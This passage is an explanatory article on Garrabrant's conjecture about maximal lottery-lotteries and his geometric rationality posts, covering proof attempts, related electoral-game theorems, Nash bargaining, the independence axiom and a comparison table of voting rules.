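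Garrabrant found a gap in the claim about smooth rivals. If 90% of voters care only about keeping X out, a smoothly spread rival gives X some chance of winning, so it cannot beat a lottery that excludes X. The commenter fixed the gap by treating each subset of the candidates separately, and Garrabrant accepted the fix.

The limit was a worse problem. Suppose a voter values Y at 1, X at 2/3 and Z at 0. The voter prefers a lottery that elects Y with probability slightly above 2/3, and Z otherwise, to the certain election of X. At exactly 2/3, the voter is indifferent and the lottery loses that vote. The commenter used this effect in a three-voter example. Every lottery-lottery in a sequence beats X in 2/9 of comparisons and loses in 4/9, but the limit of the sequence never beats X and still loses in 4/9. Smoothly spread rivals close to X cannot reveal this problem, because they lose the support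 of a voter who wants only X. The commenter then retracted the proof. The algorithm might never produce such a sequence, but showing that would take a different argument.

Another commenter proposed a weaker definition, under which a lottery-lottery is maximal if no rival has more than a 50% chance of being strictly preferred to it. A standard fixed-point theorem shows that such a lottery-lottery exists, but Garrabrant thought the definition too weak. If every voter has the same favourite, a lottery-lottery can elect that candidate half the time, do anything at all the other half, and still qualify. The commenter suggested instead minimising the highest chance any rival has of being strictly preferred. That would elect a unanimous favourite, and a minimum always exists, but minimising the chance of a strict defeat is not the same as dominating every rival.

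In a third attempt, the commenter looked only for near-optimal lottery-lotteries, which no rival beats by more than an arbitrarily small margin. The commenter proved that these exist if there is always a "stably good response". This is a response that does almost as well as a tie against a given lottery-lottery, and still does so when that opponent changes slightly. Copying the opponent guarantees a tie, but a slight change by the opponent can then win over many voters at once. Nobody in the thread proved that a stably good response always exists.

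The last approach changes the electorate instead of the definition. It blurs the voters' utilities slightly, so that exact ties between different lotteries have probability zero. It then finds a maximal lottery-lottery for the blurred electorate and reduces the blur towards zero. The candidates' overall chances of winning have at least one limit, which could serve as the result.

Blurred electorates always have a maximal lottery-lottery. The only remaining jump in the payoffs is between identical and nearly identical lotteries, and it could prevent a maximal lottery-lottery from existing only at a lottery that beats everything near it. Since expected utility is linear, the same voters favour a small step and a large step in the same direction, so such a lottery beats every other lottery and is itself maximal. But the limit may depend on how one blurs the electorate. If two candidates have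 exactly half the voters each and the blur slightly favours one of them, that candidate wins. The commenter could not find a way to choose among the limits that preserves lottery independence.

Payor later worried about the same sensitivity when coalitions are close to 50%. He thought it would make approximations hard to compute, and suspected that it also broke the existence proof. The two problems seem to be separate. The proof breaks because payoffs jump when a lottery changes while the electorate stays fixed. When an electorate is almost evenly split between two candidates, a few voters can reverse the result, but a maximal lottery-lottery exists whichever candidate is ahead. Ordinary maximal lotteries have the same instability, and they always exist.

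### Related results on elections and games

Political theorists had already studied almost the same game. In one standard model of elections, two politicians each announce a policy to win as many votes as possible, and indifferent voters toss a coin. This is Garrabrant's game if the policies are lotteries over candidates. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, wrote that it was not known whether such games always have mixed equilibria.

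Existence is easier to prove if the tie-breaking rule can vary. Duggan and Jackson (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, proved that an equilibrium exists if indifferent voters may use a biased coin, as long as they treat the two politicians alike. Their model includes lotteries. This equilibrium is a better substitute for a maximal lottery-lottery than the weakened definition provides, because a candidate whom more than half the voters prefer to every other lottery still wins for certain. The case of a fair coin, which Garrabrant's definition requires, remains open.

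There are partial results for the fair coin. Duggan (2007), in *Equilibrium existence for zero-sum games and spatial models of elections*, proved existence for three voters choosing among policies on several issues, and gave a simpler proof of a 1978 theorem by Kramer for a continuum of voters. He also gave a nine-voter example that violates a key condition of his theorem. These results don't automatically cover lotteries, because spatial models usually assume curved utility functions, while expected utility is linear.

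*Competition for a Majority* (Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, 2013) comes closer. Its theorem guarantees an equilibrium if a player facing a tie can always take a small step that avoids ties and does at least as well. This is always possible for lotteries that give every candidate some chance, because a step in one direction wins some of the tied voters and the opposite step wins the rest. At the edge of the triangle, one of the two steps may be unavailable. The paper shows that the condition still holds for Blotto games with fair coins, where each player wants to win as many battlefields as possible. This extends the three-leader result to any larger number of voters who each want only to lead.

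However, the condition does not hold in every election. Barelli and colleagues give an example with seven voters and lotteries over three outcomes, in which one outcome beats every other lottery by at least four votes to three. That outcome is a maximal lottery-lottery on its own, but every nearby lottery loses to it, so the condition fails. The condition also fails whenever a finite electorate has a lottery Condorcet winner.

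Two papers from 2026 make much broader claims. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study games in which any number of players compete to be closest to the most targets. If the targets are voters and the positions are lotteries, the two-player version is Garrabrant's game, at least when every voter has a single favourite. The paper states that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists for any number of players, which would prove the conjecture for those electorates. But the claim is too strong as worded, because the stated conditions also allow the restricted game with a, b and x above, which has no equilibrium. Their main result is that with large numbers of players, the equilibrium approaches the distribution of voters' first choices, which is random dictatorship.

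Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, prove that every game with bounded payoffs, including Garrabrant's, has an equilibrium, but they use a looser notion of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many events. In the game of naming the larger number, a player can then give every number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1, which beats any number the opponent names. In the same way, a lottery-lottery can give Y a probability that is above 2/3, but by less than any positive amount. The retracted proof lost this information in the limit.

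Nobody could draw a lottery from such a distribution, but it would determine an overall chance for each candidate, and an election could use those chances directly. The theorem neither shows that the chances are unique nor settles Garrabrant's conjecture, which is about ordinary probabilities. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample. Garrabrant stopped working on the problem in 2022 but offered to write a paper with anyone who proved the conjecture.

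## Geometric rationality: bargaining instead of adding utilities

A month after the voting posts, Garrabrant took up the related problem of how to turn several people's utilities into one decision without adding them. He published seven posts on it between 21 and 27 November 2022 and called the approach geometric rationality. These posts contain his case against adding utilities, which supports Nash bargaining rather than maximal lotteries.

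### The missing scale

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines making a decision without knowing which of the affected people you are. A utilitarian picks the option with the highest average expected utility across everyone you might be. An egalitarian picks the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

Both require numbers that can't be derived from people's preferences. Preferences between gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. If Alice's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, then 5, 25 and 45 describe the same preferences. Before adding her utilities to Bob's, someone has to decide how much one unit of hers counts against one unit of his, and neither person's choices determine this.

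Garrabrant distinguishes between three missing quantities, which are each person's weight (the probability of being that person), zero point and scale. Utilitarians need the weights and scales, which are easy to mistake for a single number because they are multiplied together. Egalitarians need the zero points and scales. He thinks there is some hope of finding the weights, which seem to him partly empirical, and the zero points, which could come from some achievable default world. He has no suggestion for how to find the scales.

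The choice of scale can determine who gets nearly all the resources under either rule, but in opposite directions. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, so a utilitarian gives him nearly everything. His Oscar the Grouch never gets more than a bazillionth of a unit from anything, so an egalitarian gives nearly everything to Oscar.

This argument is about satisfying preferences. The commenter Anthony DiGiovanni objected that most utilitarians want to maximise welfare, and wouldn't feel obliged to make paperclips just because 99.99% of agents wanted them. Garrabrant agreed that he should have said he meant preference utilitarianism. Someone who believes that welfare has a natural unit can therefore accept his argument about preferences and still add up welfare. Another commenter, Caspar Oesterheld, knew of no solid foundation for such a unit.

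### Where the two rules agree

Garrabrant's main result is that, for any given weights and zero points, some choice of scales makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same option. He assumes that the group can randomise and that some option gives everyone positive utility.

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weight. Option X gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, while option Y gives Alice 0 and Bob 1. The utilitarian chooses X. The egalitarian chooses Y with probability 10/11, which gives each of them 10/11. If we divide each person's utilities by what they would get from a fair coin flip (5 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob), X gives Alice 2, Y gives Bob 2, and the coin flip gives each of them 1. The egalitarian then chooses the coin flip, and the utilitarian can't do better, because every lottery over X and Y has the same average.

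The general proof starts with the option A that maximises the weighted average of the logarithms of people's expected utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant adds the same amount to this average for every option, so A still maximises it. We can therefore rescale everyone's utilities so that A gives each person an expected utility of 1.

If some option B had a higher weighted average utility than A, say 1 + ε, we could mix a small probability p of B into A. Near 1, the logarithm of a number rises as fast as the number itself, so the average logarithm of utility would rise at a rate of ε as p increased from zero. But A already maximises the average logarithm, so no such B exists and A is a utilitarian choice. A is also the egalitarian choice, because any option that gave nobody less than 1 and somebody more would have an average above 1.

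Maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight. When utilities are measured from the zero points, this is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash devised for two people who must agree on an option or accept a default. Garrabrant's version allows any number of people and unequal weights. In *The Geometric Expectation*, he treats such a weighted product as a kind of average, to be used alongside the ordinary one.

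Garrabrant first claimed that the scales were almost unique. He corrected this after Oesterheld noticed that the post showed only that the Nash solution has this property, not that other options lack it. If egalitarianism means only maximising the lowest utility, several options can qualify. In Garrabrant's counterexample, three people have equal weight. The first can have any utility a up to 1, and the other two can have any b and c with b² + c² ≤ 1. If the first person's scale is small enough, that person is always the worst off, so maximising the lowest utility requires a = 1 but allows any division between the other two. Any efficient division that gives both of them something then also maximises total utility under some scaling.

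The utilities are unique again if everyone must also end up with the same utility. We can scale utilities so that this shared value is 1. If an option that gives everyone 1 is utilitarian, no alternative has an average utility above 1, so none has an average logarithm above 0, this option's own value. The option is therefore the Nash solution, and the utilities it gives are unique, although different actions may produce them.

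Nash bargaining thus removes the need for a common scale, but it still needs zero points. Suppose 51% of people prefer candidate A and 49% prefer candidate B, and everyone assigns 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other. If everyone's zero point is 0, Nash bargaining gives A a 51% chance. If the majority could secure a utility of 0.5 without an agreement, its zero point would be 0.5 and A's chance would rise to 75.5%.

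### A couple that breaks the independence axiom

Garrabrant then applies the same formula to a single agent. A preference between lotteries is geometrically rational if there are utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to 1, such that the agent always prefers the lottery L with the larger value of

E[U₁(L)]^w₁ × E[U₂(L)]^w₂ × …

With one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with more than one may strictly prefer a coin flip to either of its outcomes, which an expected utility maximiser never does. He offered the definition for one post only and did not think it good enough for general use.

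The utility functions can belong to parts of one person. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, one part of you wants to save the world and has two thirds of the power, while another wants to play video games and has one third. There are five types of world, and time spent trying to save the world is five times as effective in type 5 as in type 1. Under the formula, you work full-time in types 3, 4 and 5 and play full-time in types 1 and 2. The astronomical number that the first part attaches to saving the world would outweigh the video games if the utilities were added, but it doesn't affect the formula's result.

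His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like that much more than Boston, while Alice likes California and Boston about equally. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but his description fits values for Atlanta, Boston and California of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 for Alice and 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for Bob, with the two weighted equally.

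| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.459 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The couple chooses Boston when California isn't a possibility. When California is likely but not certain, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob does so well in California that Alice should get her way if it falls through. This reversal breaks the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same chance of California into both options can't reverse the preference between them. Adding the utilities would favour Boston both times.

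The usual objection is that someone can exploit such a couple. An exploiter could let them choose the Atlanta plan, tell them that the offer fell through, and then charge them a penny to switch to Boston. They would have paid a penny for a plan they could have had for free. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to switch, because they still care about the worlds in which Bob got the job even after learning that those worlds aren't real. Decision theorists on LessWrong call this attitude updateless.

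*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) supports Garrabrant with a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and judge each choice only by what is still possible. An agent who gives up the second condition can violate the axiom and still be safe from exploitation. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. The post also quotes a December 2022 comment in which Garrabrant went further, calling expected utility maximisation a mistake because every argument he knew for it assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities their observations rule out.

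A commenter on the 2026 post observed that an updateless agent need not violate independence, since it can choose whole plans by expected utility. Updatelessness protects the couple from exploitation, but their reason for preferring Atlanta is fairness. Another commenter objected that resolute choice needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. The choice of moment matters for the couple because, with the numbers above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California is more than about 63%. If the chance was 80% last week but 5% last year, Alice's claim to Atlanta depends on which of those dates they treat as the starting point.

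### Harsanyi, insurance and the facts

Several commenters thought the couple should not break the axiom at all. Closed Limelike Curves, a pseudonymous blogger, appealed to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* calls it one of the more compelling arguments for utilitarianism. Suppose that each member of a group has a utility function, that the group has one too, and that the group likes x at least as much as y whenever every member does. Then, as Diffractor summarises the theorem in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions plus a constant.

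On this view, only a weighted sum should be called a group's preferences. Nash bargaining is a procedure that a group might adopt for practical reasons, and calling it a kind of rationality confuses people. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob could have preferences if the couple couldn't. This is a good objection if Bob also has parts that want different things.

The theorem can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the group maximises expected utility and therefore satisfies the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects. It also doesn't supply the missing scale, since it allows any non-negative weights. It does show that a group that respects unanimous preferences can satisfy independence only by adding utilities, so Garrabrant has to give up independence to avoid adding them.

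A second commenter proposed an insurance contract. If the offer fell through, the couple would move to Boston and Bob would compensate Alice. If Bob could transfer utility to Alice one for one, a transfer of 0.35 in Boston would leave her with 0.85 and him with 0.15. Both would be better off than in Atlanta, where she gets 0.8 and he gets 0.1. Garrabrant accepted that if such transfers are possible at a fixed exchange rate, the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate whoever loses. But he was assuming that efficient compensation was impossible, which is why he had made the decision a big one.

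This is a substantial concession, because money often makes compensation possible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an extreme case. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to her and $10 million to him. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, so she gets 50 cents and he gets $500 million. If he can pay her, he should take every token and give her half the money, which leaves them with $500 million each. A commenter doubted that dividing the money equally was fair when Bob's ability to use the tokens created nearly all the value. However they split the money, willingness to pay provides a common scale that preferences alone lack, so the case against adding utilities is strongest where people can't trade.

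A third objection was that the couple could have an ordinary utility function that values Bob's satisfaction in worlds where he gets the offer and Alice's in worlds where he doesn't. Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, so the couple would not have violated the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* answers arguments of this kind by arguing that no behaviour could violate independence if outcomes can include any fact about how they came about.

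The couple's fallback depends on how likely the offer was, not only on whether it came. If the offer was 50% likely, the product is 0.375 with Boston as the fallback and about 0.358 with Atlanta, so they would choose Boston. No fixed set of utilities for "Atlanta without an offer" and "Boston without an offer" reproduces both choices. The commenter saw this as a fault in geometric rationality and asked why an agent's preferences should change with its beliefs. Garrabrant considers it the point of the example, because a fair share depends on what each person stood to gain.

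When a reader praised the sequence's solid theoretical grounding, Garrabrant replied that he didn't think it had much. He had been holding the posts back to develop that grounding, but gave up and published what he had because the community wanted orientation after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Concave Utility Question*, from April 2023, he asked whether some weaker axioms guarantee a concave utility function, one that rates a mixture of two lotteries at least as highly as the weighted average of their ratings. They do not, but a commenter proved that they guarantee a function that never rates a mixture below the worse of the two lotteries.

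### Lorxus's geometric lottery-lotteries

In 2024 Lorxus proposed a voting rule that scores each lottery-lottery by the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. One lottery-lottery dominates another if its score is higher. A ranking by score can't contain cycles, and because scores change continuously with the probabilities, some lottery-lottery always has the highest score. This proves existence for Lorxus's rule, but not for the rule in Garrabrant's conjecture, which compares two lottery-lotteries by which one a random voter is likelier to prefer.

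Lorxus motivated the change with an electorate of three blocs.

| Share of voters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

Garrabrant's rule elects A with certainty because A is the favourite of 51% of voters. A also has a higher average utility than B, 0.306 compared with 0.2908. But A's geometric mean is 0, because some voters get nothing from A, while B's is about 0.080.

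The example is weaker than it seems because Lorxus compared only A and B. C has an ordinary average of 0.49, so a utilitarian would elect C. Instead of B, the geometric rule would choose a lottery that gives A a 51% chance and C a 49% chance, which scores about 0.385.

In a follow-up, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Are Probably Not Unique*, Lorxus states that the construction is the Nash bargaining solution. The score depends only on each candidate's overall chance, so the outer lottery, on which Garrabrant's rule depended, no longer affects the result. Many lottery-lotteries can therefore tie for the best score. The follow-up also replaces consistency with a new criterion called modularity. This seems unnecessary, because a lottery that maximises the average logarithm in each of two electorates also maximises it in their union.

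Garrabrant objected that Lorxus had redefined Garrabrant's rule as Nash bargaining while keeping the old vocabulary, and had then proved that the redefined rule exists because Nash bargaining always has a solution. The new rule was also not majoritarian, although Garrabrant had intended his to be. Lorxus accepted that the proof did not cover the original rule.

The difference matters most when there is a compromise. In the earlier 51–49 election with a compromise candidate whom everyone values at 0.9, Garrabrant's voting rule elects the majority's favourite, while Nash bargaining elects the compromise. Nash bargaining also never selects a lottery when everyone prefers another. It therefore chooses anarchy in the three-leader election when anarchy is worth 0.4 to each voter, but a maximal lottery-lottery would not.

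But the rule is not strategy-proof. If the whole majority claims that the compromise is worth only 0.4 to them, the rule gives their favourite an 18% chance and the compromise an 82% chance. This raises the majority's true expected utility from 0.9 to about 0.92 and lowers the minority's from 0.9 to 0.735.

### Four rules, two elections

The table compares the rules on two elections. In the three-leader election, each person's utility is 1 for leading, 0 for being led and 0.1 for anarchy. In the 51/49 split between two candidates, each voter's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for the other. The sum rule adds these utilities as given, while Nash bargaining uses 0 as everyone's zero point and gives each voter equal weight. Doubling the minority's utilities in the second election would make the minority's candidate win under the sum rule, but would not change the results of the other three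 rules.

| Rule | Three leaders or anarchy | 51/49 split |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Any leader, or any lottery over the three | First candidate for certain |
| Maximal lottery | Anarchy for certain | First candidate for certain |
| Maximal lottery-lottery | Each leader with probability 1/3 | First candidate for certain |
| Nash bargaining | Each leader with probability 1/3 | First candidate 51%, second 49% |
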